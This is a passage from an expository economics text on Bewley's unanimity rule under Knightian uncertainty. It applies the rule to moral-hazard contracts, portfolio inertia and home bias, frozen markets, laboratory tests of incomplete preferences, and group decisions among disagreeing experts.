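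This account relies mainly on bargaining costs and on each side's uncertainty about what the other really thinks, and only slightly on inertia. Bewley concedes that his argument for long contracts applies to any model in which asymmetric information makes bargaining costly. Evidence of rigid wages or long contracts would therefore not show that people follow the unanimity rule.

### Why a contract may pay a wage and a bonus

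Theorems support a different link between Knightian uncertainty and simple contracts. In the standard model of *moral hazard*, an owner hires a worker whose effort she cannot observe, so she makes his pay depend on output. The best contract may specify a different payment for every level of output, and small changes in the probabilities may change it considerably. *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model* (Rigotti 2001) assumes instead that the worker is new to the firm and has a set of priors for each level of effort, while the owner has a single prior. Both are risk neutral. The worker's status quo is what he would earn by rejecting the contract (his outside option).

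An invented case shows how this simplifies the contract. The table gives the owner's probabilities.

| Value of output | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if he works hard | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability if he does not | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For each level of effort, the worker's priors are all the mixtures of the owner's prior, with weight 3/4, and any other distribution, with weight 1/4. Working hard lowers his payoff by 1, and his outside option is worth 2. The cheapest contract that makes him work hard pays a wage of 1.33, plus a bonus of 4.44 if output is 10. Under his least favourable prior, accepting this contract is worth 2 to him whether or not he works hard. A tiny increase in the bonus, with a smaller cut in the wage, makes accepting and working hard better than his outside option under every prior. Accepting without working hard is still no better than the outside option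 under the least favourable prior, so inertia rules it out.

Paying extra for an output of 5 would only make the contract more expensive. The owner expects to pay 0.3 for each unit of the extra payment, but the worker values it at only 0.225 under his least favourable prior, so she can cut his wage by no more than 0.225. She therefore pays the same for outputs of 0 and 5. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), in *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, give general conditions under which the only optimal contract divides output levels into two groups and pays a flat wage plus a bonus for one group. Dumav and Khan find that, under suitable conditions and three different attitudes to ambiguity, two-part contracts are enough to make a worker choose a given action. Their result is weaker in one respect, since other contracts may induce the same action at a lower cost.

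The model also bears on who should own the firm. If the worker had only the owner's prior, the owner could sell him the firm, and he would then work hard for his own benefit. With his set of priors, he would pay at most 1.88 for it, less than the 2.94 she expects to earn by employing him under the contract. Rigotti proves a similar result for the case with two actions and two output levels, and proposes that owners are the people who face less Knightian uncertainty. This proposal resembles Bewley's account of entrepreneurs, and both are conjectures about real firms.

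The contract in the example works only if the worker has inertia. One of his priors gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.375, 0.225 and 0.4 whether he works hard or not, so under that prior hard work takes effort without raising his expected pay. No contract can therefore make him prefer hard work to slacking under every prior. Inertia solves this problem when he compares each plan with his outside option, but he may no longer be able to take that option once he has signed. In that case, he works hard only if he treats the plan he signed up for as his new status quo.

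## Explaining fixed portfolios and home bias

Bewley's rule could explain why many people leave their savings in whatever they first held, and why investors as a group own mostly domestic shares. An investor trading at market prices needs nobody else's agreement, so her own priors and starting position determine what she does.

### The range of holdings an investor keeps

As an illustration, suppose an investor divides her wealth between a safe asset and a stock fund. If she puts a share x of it in the fund, her position is worth

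m·x − 0.08·x²

per year, where m is the fund's expected return in excess of the safe rate. The second term is the cost of risk. It has this size for someone with a risk aversion coefficient of 4 if the fund's annual return has a standard deviation of 20%. She knows the standard deviation, but can only say that m is between 0.02 and 0.06.

Moving from a share x to a share y changes the value by

(y − x)·[m − 0.08·(x + y)]

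Buying more of the fund is better under every prior only if x + y is below 0.02/0.08 = 0.25. Selling some of it is better under every prior only if x + y is above 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. No purchase meets its condition if she holds 0.125 or more, and no sale does if she holds 0.375 or less. She therefore keeps any share from 0.125 to 0.375, whereas a Bayesian who expects m to be 0.04 holds exactly 0.25.

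An investor who starts with nothing in the fund buys some but ends with a share below 0.25, while one who starts with a share of 0.5 sells some but ends above 0.25. The two can hold different portfolios permanently even if their priors are identical.

Cao, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Fear of the Unknown*, apply the unanimity rule to portfolios in this way. They also assume uncertainty only about expected returns, because variances are much easier to estimate. When several changes pass the test, their investor chooses the one with the highest minimum gain, as under the anchored rule described earlier. In the example, she therefore stops at the nearest edge of the range, which is 0.125 if she started at 0 and 0.375 if she started at 0.5.

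They also suggest a milder rule, under which she ignores the few priors least favourable to a change. If she weighted all values of m from 0.02 to 0.06 equally and required a change to be better under only nine tenths of them, she would keep any share from 0.15 to 0.35.

Owning none of the fund requires more doubt. The investor stays at 0 only if at least one of her priors puts the fund's expected return no higher than the safe rate. She would not buy if m ranged from −0.01 to 0.05, for example. *Who would invest only in the risk-free asset?* (Azevedo, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version for maxmin investors who can trade many assets continuously. A maxmin investor holds only the safe asset exactly when, under at least one of her priors, no trading strategy has a higher expected return than the safe asset. Under that prior, any other strategy adds risk without adding expected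 return, so a risk-averse person rejects it. The condition also applies to Bewley's investor if she starts with only the safe asset, because maxmin and Bewley's rule accept the same changes from a sure position.

### When maxmin investors stay put

With m between 0.02 and 0.06, a maxmin investor evaluates every positive share at m = 0.02, so she holds 0.125 whatever she held before. If good news raises the range to 0.03 to 0.07, she increases her share to 0.1875. A Bewley investor who holds 0.25 does not trade, because under the new range she keeps any share from 0.1875 to 0.4375.

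Maxmin investors can show inertia too, but the best-known case is when they hold none of the asset. Dow and Werlang (1988), in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, used a closely related rule, in which probabilities need not add up to 1. They showed that a person will neither buy an uncertain asset nor sell it short over a range of prices, and that greater aversion to uncertainty widens this range. Under expected utility there is only one such price. *Econometrica* published their result as *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (1992). According to *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022), it was meant to explain why people stay out of the stock market.

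A holding of zero is special because the worst prior changes there. If m is between −0.01 and 0.05, a maxmin investor evaluates any purchase at −0.01 and any short sale at 0.05, so both look like losses, even after a small price change. Once she owns some of the fund, she uses the same prior to evaluate slightly larger and slightly smaller holdings, so any change in the lowest m changes her holding.

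Mukerji and Tallon, in *Ellsberg's 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*, define portfolio inertia as a range of prices at which a person strictly prefers to hold none of an asset. Bewley's investor finds holding none incomparable with holding some and would keep either position, so she does not have inertia in this sense.

Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, point out that maxmin can also produce inertia at a risky position. In one of their examples, the investor thinks that a higher expected return comes with higher risk, but she does not know how much of either to expect. Adapted to the fund, her position could be worth

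(m + θ)·x − (0.08 + 4θ)·x²

where she knows m, and θ is anything from 0 to 0.02. At x = 0.25 the terms in θ cancel. Below that share she worries about a low return, and above it about high risk. For any m from 0.04 to 0.06 she holds exactly 0.25, so small changes in m have no effect. But she would move to 0.25 from any other share. Her inertia comes from the fact that this position removes her uncertainty, whereas a Bewley investor's inertia depends on where she started.

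A maxmin investor's inertia may also disappear if she has another source of uncertain income. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) finds that this happens when the income and the asset's payoff are linearly independent. In the insurance example, Ann was willing to trade under maxmin because her harvest was uncertain.

The two rules also differ in how investors leave a market. Suppose both investors hold 0.125 of the fund and a crisis widens the range for m, which now runs from −0.01 to 0.09. The maxmin investor sells everything. The Bewley investor keeps her share and would start selling only if her highest estimate of m fell below 0.02. If neither had owned the fund before the crisis, neither would buy it now.

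### Few stocks, and mostly domestic ones

Standard portfolio theory recommends spreading money over many stocks, because their risks partly cancel. Yet Barber and Odean found that customers of a large American discount broker held 4.3 stocks on average, with a median of 2.6. Cao and colleagues explain this by investors' doubts about expected returns. Exchanging part of a portfolio of few stocks for new ones lowers its risk, but the new stocks might return less than the old ones. The gain from lower risk shrinks as the number of stocks grows, until it no longer outweighs this doubt.

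They build the set of priors from past returns. The expected difference between two returns can lie up to β standard errors above or below its historical average, so a larger β widens the set. With β = 2, the range is about as wide as a 95% confidence interval. Their example has 500 similar stocks with a standard deviation of 50%, correlations of 0.5 and 100 past observations. If β is 2 and the investor's risk aversion coefficient is 1, she does not add to a portfolio of four stocks.

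This result depends heavily on risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, which they use in their study of international portfolios, the same formula gives 13 stocks, and at 3 it gives 27. The model can therefore explain a portfolio of three or four stocks only for people who are not very risk-averse or who have very wide sets of priors.

*Home bias* is the tendency to invest a larger share of a portfolio in domestic assets than those assets' share of the world market. Cao and colleagues measure it as the domestic share of investors' stock portfolios minus the domestic market's share of the world market. If a country's stocks make up 10% of the world market and its investors hold 80% of their stock portfolios in them, its home bias is 70 percentage points. They cite French and Poterba (1991) as an early study of the puzzle.

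One possible cause of home bias is that investors have wider priors for foreign stocks. In the illustration below, a home fund and a foreign fund are equally risky, and their returns are uncorrelated. The investor's uncertainty about one fund is also unrelated to her uncertainty about the other. A Bayesian who expects m to be 0.04 for both funds puts 0.25 of her wealth in each. The last column assumes that a Bewley investor starts with 0.5 of her wealth in the home fund and none in the foreign fund, and uses the anchored rule.

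| Range of m, home | Range of m, foreign | Maxmin holdings (home, foreign) | Bewley holdings (home, foreign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.31, 0.06 |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.09 | 0.19, 0 | 0.31, 0 |
| 0 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.08 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

In the second and third rows, both investors prefer the home fund because they know more about it. Epstein and Miao (2003) used this difference in knowledge to produce home bias in a market equilibrium without a status quo. Uppal and Wang (2003) also explained home bias without a status quo, but Epstein and Schneider class Uppal and Wang's approach among the "smooth" models. In these models, people almost never stay out of a market altogether, so the models have difficulty explaining investors who own no foreign stocks.

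In the last row, the investor is equally uncertain about both funds. Only the Bewley investor shows home bias, because she already holds domestic stocks. A foreigner with the same priors who started with the opposite portfolio would keep that one. Cao and colleagues consider this the main advantage of their model. Domestic entrepreneurs are usually the first owners of a country's firms, so the shares tend to stay in domestic hands.

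Their model also predicts that a temporary intervention can have lasting effects. If a government privatises a company by giving shares to citizens, many will keep shares they would never have bought. In models without a status quo, people would sell the shares unless their beliefs had changed.

Cao and colleagues used annual stock returns from 1975 to 2006 for four countries to see how much uncertainty is needed. They assumed investors began with only domestic stocks and could exchange some of them for a world portfolio. The table shows the estimated gain from the best mix, expressed as a sure return, and the β at which investors would stop diversifying.

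| Country | Gain from diversifying | β needed to stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | about 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0.6% | about 0.5 |
| Germany | 6.2% | above 2 |
| Japan | 10.7% | slightly below 3 |

British and American investors have no reason to diversify if their uncertainty is as large as half a standard error. For German and Japanese investors to have no reason to diversify, their sets of priors would have to be wider than a 95% confidence interval. The model is therefore convincing for Britain and the United States, but it explains complete home bias in Japan only if investors almost disregard past returns.

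Prices may reveal little about whether some investors follow the unanimity rule. In the equilibrium version of the model, some investors follow it and the rest are Bayesian. If uncertainty is high enough in both countries, those who follow the rule do not trade, and prices are the same as if everyone were Bayesian.

Bundling assets can overcome inertia when the investor's doubts about them offset each other. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a pool of mortgages that a bank has cut into opaque parts, where a loss on one part is a gain on another. Suppose two foreign funds have expected excess returns of 0.04 + θ and 0.04 − θ, and θ can be anything from −0.06 to 0.06. An investor who owns neither and considers them separately buys neither. If one product holds both in equal amounts, its expected excess return is 0.04 under every prior, and she buys it. The paired bets work the same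 way. Cao and colleagues suggest that mutual funds also help because an investor has to get used to only one new asset.

### Markets that stop trading

The same doubts can stop trade in a security that people used to exchange easily. In another invented example, a seller owns 2 units of a security and a buyer owns none. Each unit a person holds adds risk, which lowers the value of another unit to them by 1. Both at first estimate the payoff at 100, give or take 0.5. Bad news then lowers the estimate to 90, give or take 5. The table shows the prices at which each would trade a small amount.

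| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays at most (both rules) | 99.5 | 85 |
| Bewley seller accepts at least | 98.5 | 93 |
| Maxmin seller accepts at least | 97.5 | 83 |

Two Bayesians would still trade after the news, because the seller bears more risk than the buyer. Bewley's traders stop trading as soon as the doubt reaches 1 in either direction, because the buyer worries that the payoff will be low and the seller worries about giving up a high one. Bewley's rule therefore predicts a wide gap between bids and offers and few sales. A maxmin seller worries only about a low payoff on the units she owns, so maxmin predicts sales at depressed prices.

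Carlier and Dana (2011), in *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known*, list Easley and O'Hara among the economists who have used incomplete preferences to explain why people stay out of financial markets. Easley and O'Hara's work on the liquidity crisis, mentioned in the previous section, therefore belongs with the Bewley-style explanations, in which both buyers and sellers are reluctant to trade.

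Maxmin can also stop trade in an asset, but mainly when somebody has to sell it short. *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Financial Markets* (Mukerji and Tallon, 2000) studies assets that nobody owns at the start, so every buyer needs a short seller to promise the payoff. Part of each payoff depends on events specific to one firm, such as whether customers like a new product. The buyer fears that this part will be low, and the short seller fears that it will be high. If this part varies enough compared with the rest of the payoff, and people are uncertain enough about it, nobody trades the asset. Spreading money over many such assets doesn't help, because the investor may be wrong about each of them in the same direction.

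### Evidence from investors and other explanations

Studies of real portfolios, many of which Cao and colleagues review, show that people keep the investments they have and favour familiar ones. Madrian and Shea, and Ameriks and Zeldes, found that people keep the default option in their retirement plans for long periods without changing the composition. Benartzi (2001) found that retirement plans in a sample of S&P 500 firms held about a third of their assets in the employer's stock.

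Inertia explains why employees keep shares their employer gave them. It explains less clearly why they also put about a quarter of the contributions they controlled into company stock. Cao and colleagues can account for this because they treat an option as the status quo if it is familiar, simple, salient or the default, whereas Bewley limits the status quo to what a person has or plans to do. The broader definition fits more of the evidence but is harder to refute, since an observer can often find something familiar about whatever an investor chose.

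Trading costs can produce the same fixed portfolios. In the first example, a Bayesian who expects m to be 0.04 and invests for one year would also keep any share from 0.125 to 0.375 if she paid 2% of any amount she bought or sold. Cao and colleagues calculate that for a stock with a standard deviation of 50% and 100 past observations, setting β to 1 has about the same effect as a 5% trading cost.

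Trading costs, unlike doubt about the yearly return, matter less over longer periods. An investor pays the trading cost once but earns the higher return every year, so over ten years the cost in the example would have to be about 20% to have the same effect. Costs also seem too small to explain why some rich people own no stocks, a point Vissing-Jorgensen made about fixed yearly costs. But people who never reconsider their retirement plans may not be paying attention, which would explain their behavior without doubts about returns or trading costs.

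Better information about nearby companies could also justify local investment. If so, investors should do better with local stocks than with distant ones. Seasholes and Zhu (2005) found that individual American investors' local picks performed worse than their remote ones. These investors may still have believed they knew more about local companies. Surveys by Shiller and others found that both individuals and portfolio managers were more pessimistic about foreign stocks than about domestic ones. Cao and colleagues regard this as support for their model, but a Bayesian with a low estimate for foreign returns would also buy few foreign stocks. A survey that asked for ranges instead of single forecasts could help distinguish the two explanations.

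People may also invest at home to hedge, since domestic assets may protect them against changes in exchange rates or local prices. Hedging does not explain why employees buy their employer's stock, because their wages and savings are then both likely to fall if the company does badly. Cao and colleagues maintain that no single conventional explanation, such as trading costs, taxes, political risk, information or hedging, accounts for the size of home bias, and Han (2017) repeats this claim. Several of these causes could still explain it together, and the estimates for Germany and Japan suggest that Knightian uncertainty also has to be combined with them to explain it.

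Familiarity may matter even when uncertainty does not, as the title of *Experimental Evidence Of Source Preference Home Bias Explained By Familiarity Not Ambiguity* (2023) indicates. Where uncertainty does matter, investors may be following a rule other than Bewley's. *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) notes that research on investment with imprecise beliefs has mostly used "robust utility maximization", a form of maxmin. A finding that uncertainty-averse people own fewer foreign stocks would fit both rules, but evidence that people with the same beliefs keep different portfolios because they started with them would favour Bewley's.

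Whether home bias is a mistake also depends on which explanation is right. Bhamra and Uppal (2018), in *Does Household Finance Matter?*, estimate that a bias towards familiar assets lowers a household's portfolio return by only about 1% a year, but that the welfare loss is four times as large once they include the bias's effects on saving and on how the household divides its wealth between assets. Such estimates have to evaluate the household's choices under a single probability distribution. An investor with many priors may accept the estimate under that distribution and still not prefer any other portfolio to the one she holds.

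## Telling Knightian inertia from other causes by experiment

Trading costs and inattention can lead investors to leave their portfolios unchanged, just as Bewley's rule can, and it is rarely possible to tell from data on real investors which is responsible. In a laboratory, an experimenter can remove trading costs, require subjects to make a choice, and vary only what they know about the odds. But the experimenter cannot remove subjects' dislike of losses or their fear of regretting a switch, so the experiment has to be designed to separate the effects of these motives from Knightian inertia.

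### What a refused bonus reveals

Danan (2005) notes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that a person's choices reveal her preferences directly only if those preferences are complete. If they are incomplete, someone who picks x over y may prefer x, be indifferent, or be unable to compare the two and have picked x only because she had to choose. A common test is to offer her a small bonus for taking y instead. If she was indifferent, she accepts. If she refuses, an economist would normally conclude that she prefers x. Bewley points out that this test cannot detect incomparability, because everyone either accepts the bonus or refuses it.

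The test is more informative if the experimenter varies which option is the status quo. A person who finds x and y incomparable will refuse to trade x for y plus a small bonus when she holds x, and will also refuse to trade y for x plus a small bonus when she holds y. Neither indifference nor a fixed preference can explain both refusals, but loss aversion and switching costs can.

In an invented example, two tickets each pay $10 if a red ball comes out of an urn, and each ticket has its own urn. A person holds one ticket and can exchange it for the other plus a bonus. If each urn's probability of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, Bewley's decision maker worries that she is giving up a 0.6 chance for a 0.4 chance. This would cost her $2, so she wants a bonus of more than $2. The loss-averse person in the table believes that each chance is one half, compares what the two tickets would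 pay in each case, and counts losses double. With a bonus of b, the exchange is worth

2 × ¼ × (b − 10) + ½ × b + ¼ × (b + 10) = 1.25b − 2.5

to her, so she also wants more than $2.

| Person | Known chance of 0.5 | Chance from 0.45 to 0.55 | Chance from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 | any bonus | any bonus | any bonus |
| Bewley's decision maker | any bonus | more than $1 | more than $2 |
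| Loss-averse person | more than $2 | more than $2 | more than $2 |
| Person with a $2 switching cost | more than $2 | more than $2 | more than $2 |

If the chances range from 0.4 to 0.6, three of these four people refuse a bonus of $1. An experimenter can identify Bewley's decision maker only by also offering the exchange with known odds, which she accepts for any bonus.

The gap between buying and selling prices gives a similar test. Bewley's rule predicts a gap only when the odds are unknown, whereas loss aversion can create one even when they are known.

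Bewley points out that his rule predicts a gap between buying and selling prices for insurance, even if the buyer is the one who would suffer the loss. Maxmin does not predict this gap. Bewley cites experiments by Einhorn and Hogarth (1985) that tend to confirm the gap for events of vague probability, but he adds that it has many other possible explanations.

### Bewley's proposed experiment

Bewley suggested showing subjects a photograph of someone whose age they do not know but the experimenter can verify. The experimenter would offer them a series of bets on the person's age. Once a subject accepted a bet, she would have to give it up to take another. The experimenter would fix the series in advance and tell subjects so, since otherwise they might choose strategically. The experimenter would then reveal the age and pay out the last bet each subject had accepted. Some bets would have to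 involve losses, so subjects might need a fixed payment for taking part.

The loosest of Bewley's three versions of inertia predicts that there is a set of priors under which every bet the subject accepts has a positive expected value and each new bet is worth at least as much as the one it replaces. Suppose the first payoff of each bet applies if the person is over 50 and the second if not. A subject accepts (3, −1), exchanges it for (−1, 3), and then exchanges that for (2.9, −1). Her first exchange makes sense only if the probability of "over 50" is at most 0.5, and her second only if it is at least 0.506. No prior meets both conditions, so her choices contradict the theory. A Bayesian's choices would never contradict it, because a single prior also counts as a set. To distinguish a Bayesian from a Knightian subject, the series should therefore include pairs of opposite bets at slightly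 favourable odds, since a Bayesian would accept at least one bet in each pair.

The strict version of inertia is harder to test because it applies only to surprises. A subject in this experiment expects more bets, so she might exchange one bet for an incomparable one as part of a plan. The strict version then predicts only that each accepted bet has a positive expected value under every prior. Bewley expected subjects in this case to behave largely as maxmin predicts, so that only erratic choices would favour his theory.

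Bewley found it hard to imagine how an experimenter could create true surprise. The alternative was to find people who already have different starting positions. For example, an experimenter could trade small insurance contracts against job loss and see whether people who might lose their jobs would pay as much for them as other people would accept to sell them. Bewley conceded that the results would be hard to interpret.

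### Are preferences incomplete?

Several experimenters have tested for incomplete preferences without giving subjects a status quo. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost. Someone who has a clear preference or is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Halevy and colleagues object that subjects may also postpone because their preferences are unstable, they like to keep their options open, or they want time to learn what they prefer.

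Even if Danan and Ziegelmeyer are right, their result does not support the Knightian explanation. Their lotteries had known odds, so subjects who hesitated were more likely to be unsure of their tastes than of the probabilities.

Another approach is to let subjects delegate a choice to an algorithm, as Nielsen and Rigotti do in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. They then do not have to assume anything about how an undecided person chooses when forced to. Halevy and colleagues point out that subjects have no monetary incentive to use this option truthfully. They add that a subject who prefers to randomize cannot train the algorithm to do so, which could also affect when she delegates.

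Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested this with an urn of unknown composition. As Halevy and colleagues describe the design, subjects compared a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn with lotteries with different known chances of winning, and they could mix the two options instead of choosing one. A Bayesian or a maxmin subject has no reason to mix across a whole range of lotteries. About half of the participants made choices inconsistent with models that assume both complete preferences and certainty independence (independence for mixtures with a sure outcome).

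Some more general models with complete preferences allow such mixing, because people can value it as a hedge. Cettolin and Riedl therefore also measured how much subjects would pay for the chance to mix. Someone who mixes to hedge should pay something for it, whereas someone who mixes because she cannot compare the options need not. In their earlier account of the work, Cettolin and Riedl reported that about half of the subjects fitted Bewley's model or Faro's variational version of it, and they also ruled out mistakes and distorted probabilities as explanations. The 2016 working paper, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, is subtitled "Evidence for Bewley Preferences", but the published article's subtitle mentions both incomplete preferences and preferences for randomization. The design supports incompleteness more directly than inertia, because an undecided subject can mix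 instead of keeping something she already has.

The 2025 experiment by Halevy and colleagues, in which subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger, rules out more alternative explanations. Each of the 218 subjects, all undergraduates in Toronto, completed 12 rounds. In 53% of rounds, their answers fitted a single prior. In 41%, they gave an interval for at least one bet, and in 43% of those rounds their answers were inconsistent with every complete preference in the general class. Of all subjects, 73% were inconsistent in this way in at least one round, and 42% in three or more. Among the 114 subjects who answered three easy check rounds correctly, these shares fall to 62% and 30%, excluding the easy rounds, so confusion cannot explain all of the inconsistency.

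Two pairs of shapes help separate indifference from incomparability. Subjects could compare the squares by judging the length of one side, but they had to consider two sides to compare the rectangles. The areas were almost the same in both pairs. Subjects' accuracy was also similar, at 58% for the squares and 55% for the rectangles.

| Subjects' answers | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 for both bets | 50% | 18% |
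| An interval for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Inconsistent with the general class of complete preferences | 19% | 28% |

Subjects were therefore more often indifferent about the squares and more often unable to compare the rectangles, although they were about equally likely to be right. This difference would not have shown up in which shape they bet on.

The intervals also provide some evidence for a set of priors. If a subject's probability that the left shape is larger runs from 0.3 to 0.6, her probability that the right one is larger should run from 0.4 to 0.7. These four limits average 0.5, as they would for any set of priors. The average was between 0.49 and 0.51 in 51% of the rounds with an interval. Under the most common models that combine complete preferences with several priors, the two upper limits should add up to no more than 1, but on average they added up to 1.26. A subject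 who centres both intervals on 0.5 without thinking about priors would produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence for the unanimity rule.

Halevy and colleagues also tested a model in which subjects minimise their greatest possible regret, and rejected it for 73% of the intervals. Their experiment had no status quo, so it could not test whether people keep one. The researchers had to replace Bewley's inertia assumption with the assumption that subjects randomize when they cannot compare two bets. In 91% of the rounds with an interval, subjects randomized between the bets on the two shapes.

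### Do people keep the status quo because the odds are unknown?

In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, Sautua (2017) gave each participant one of two equivalent gambles at random and offered a small bonus for switching to the other. Both gambles had known odds for some participants and unknown odds for others. Bewley's rule predicts that people refuse the bonus only when the odds are unknown. People who fear regret may refuse it in both cases, because someone who switches and loses might have won by staying.

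He repeated the test with 100 participants in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification* (Sautua, 2016). This time, participants picked their own starting gamble by choosing one of two dice or one of two bags of coloured balls, before they knew what it was for. The prize was $10 and the bonus for switching was 10 cents. The table shows the share who refused the bonus in each experiment.

| How participants got the first gamble | Known odds | Unknown odds |
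|---|---|---|
| At random | 31% | 49% |
| By their own choice | 47% | 61% |

Unknown odds raised the share of refusals by 18 percentage points in the original experiment and by 14 in the repetition, though the second increase was not significant at the 5% level (one-tailed p = 0.078). Sautua concludes from the full set of conditions in the original experiment that regret and indecision are equally important. In the table, however, most of the refusals under unknown odds would also be expected under known odds, where Bewley's theory predicts none. People also became more attached to a gamble when they chose it themselves, which the theory does not explain.

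The odds may also not have been truly unknown. In the repetition, an assistant decided how many of the 10 balls in each bag were red by drawing a number from 0 to 10 in front of the participants. Every composition was equally likely, so anyone who worked out the odds would have found that the chance of winning was exactly one half. Sautua uses this fact to argue that a maxmin participant would have a single prior. Bewley's decision maker would then have a single prior too and would take the bonus. The extra refusals support Bewley's theory only if participants did not work out the odds and treated them as unknown.

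The next stage of the experiment is harder to reconcile with Bewley. Participants could now split their gamble, playing both bags or both dice for $5 each instead of one for $10. If utility is linear over such small amounts, splitting amounts to half of the exchange they had just considered, without the bonus. Anyone who refused the full exchange because she could not compare the gambles should refuse half of it too. But 20 of the 30 people who had refused to switch bags chose to split, as did 13 of the 24 who had refused to switch dice. Risk aversion could explain the splitting if it were strong enough to outweigh their doubts about the other gamble. Or people who cannot compare two gambles may prefer combining them to keeping the one they have, much as Halevy's subjects randomized.

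Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, compared the same person's choices with and without a status quo. Their 143 subjects first chose between pairs of gambles. Each subject then received one gamble, which paid $10 or $4 depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag, and decided in each pair whether to exchange it for the other gamble. In the known bag, half the chips were white. For an unknown bag, the last two digits of a stock index at the time of payment determined the number of white chips. This prevented subjects from learning about the bag from the bets on offer, which had happened in a pilot. The table shows by how many percentage points owning the gamble increased the probability of choosing it.

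| Odds of the owned gamble | Alternative with known odds | Alternative with unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 4 (not significant) | 12 |
| Unknown | 10 | 1 (not significant) |

Loss aversion predicts an increase in all four cases. Bewley's rule predicts one whenever either gamble has unknown odds, and the largest one when both do. In the earlier ticket example, exchanging one unknown urn for another required a bonus of more than $2, but any bonus over $1 would have been enough if one of the urns had a known chance of one half. Maltz and Romagnoli found no significant increase when both gambles had unknown odds, the case where Bewley's rule predicts the largest. They suggest that people keep what they have when the alternative is a different kind of thing.

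A defender of Bewley could reply that subjects knew equally little about the two unknown bags. If each prior gave both bags the same chance of a white chip, doubts about that chance would largely cancel when subjects compared the bags, and they would have little reason for inertia. But then Sautua's participants, who also knew equally little about their two bags, should have accepted the bonus, so the two experiments remain difficult to explain together.

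The evidence for Bewley is clearer when subjects own a gamble with unknown odds and can exchange it for one with known odds. People tend to prefer known odds in Ellsberg's experiment, but here owning the gamble with unknown odds made people more likely to choose it. A maxmin subject would rank the two gambles the same way whether or not she owned one of them. Maltz and Romagnoli note that Roca and colleagues found the same effect of ownership in 2006.

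To find out how much of a person's inertia comes from her priors, an experimenter could measure her probability interval first and then give her a status quo. Suppose her interval for an event is 0.4 to 0.6. She pays at most $3 for a ticket that pays $10 if the event occurs, and demands at least $7 when she owns the ticket. Bewley's rule explains $2 of this $4 gap, the part between $4 and $6, and leaves the other $2 to loss aversion or other causes. A $2 gap for a $10 ticket with a known chance of one half would support that division. If the gap was $4 there too, her priors would probably have little to do with her inertia. Halevy and colleagues measured intervals without a status quo. Sautua studied the status quo without measuring intervals, as did Maltz and Romagnoli, so none of them could make this comparison.

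## Deciding for a group whose experts disagree

Finding out one person's set of priors takes a careful experiment, but a group that consults several experts can ask them for their forecasts and use those as its set. A government, board or committee can then apply Bewley's rule by treating each expert's distribution as a prior and changing the current policy only if the change has higher expected utility under all of them.

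### The procedure

Suppose a project gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and a government asks three experts for the probability of success. The experts disagree only about this probability and all use the government's utilities.

| Expert | Probability of success | Value of starting the project | Value of stopping it once it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
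| Third | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The government does not start the project, because the third expert expects a loss. If the project were already running, the government would not stop it, because the other two think stopping it would do harm. A government that averaged the forecasts would get 0.65, value the project at 0.3 and start it.

Adding an expert can shorten the list of changes that pass but never lengthen it, since each change then has to satisfy one more person. An expert who forecasts 0.6 makes no difference, because that forecast lies between the others. If the new expert forecasts 0.3, the project has to gain more than 2.33 for every unit it might lose, compared with 1.22 for the original three. A hundred more experts at 0.8 would bring the average close to 0.8 but would not change the decision.

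As with the paired bets, experts may block two projects separately but approve them together. Suppose one expert values project A at 0.6 and project B at −0.1, and another values them the other way round, so both value the pair at 0.5. If either expert is right about both projects, doing both is worthwhile. But each expert might be right only about the project they oppose, and then the pair is worth −0.2. A government that takes this possibility seriously has to include a prior for it in the set.

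### Agreement for opposite reasons

Members of a group often differ in both what they want and what they believe, and their agreement can then be misleading. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gets a utility of 1 if he wins, −5 if he loses and 0 if they do not fight. Each therefore wants to fight if he thinks his probability of winning is above 5/6, and each thinks it is at least 85%. At 85%, the expected utility of fighting is 0.1.

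The *Pareto principle*, which is basic to welfare economics, requires a group to rank one option at least as high as another if every member does. A version for strict preference would make society favour the duel. Yet the two men's utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, and no single probability makes fighting attractive to both, because the first man's chance of winning would have to be both above 5/6 and below 1/6.

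In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. He imagines an observer, such as a policymaker, who ranks options for the group and needs reasons for the ranking. In his view, people's preferences alone don't provide such reasons. Everyone may prefer a new bridge, for example, without having considered how it will redirect trade. The observer therefore has to rely on the reasons behind the preferences, which under uncertainty are people's probabilities and utilities. The observer can't do this in the duel, because nobody can accept both men's forecasts at once.

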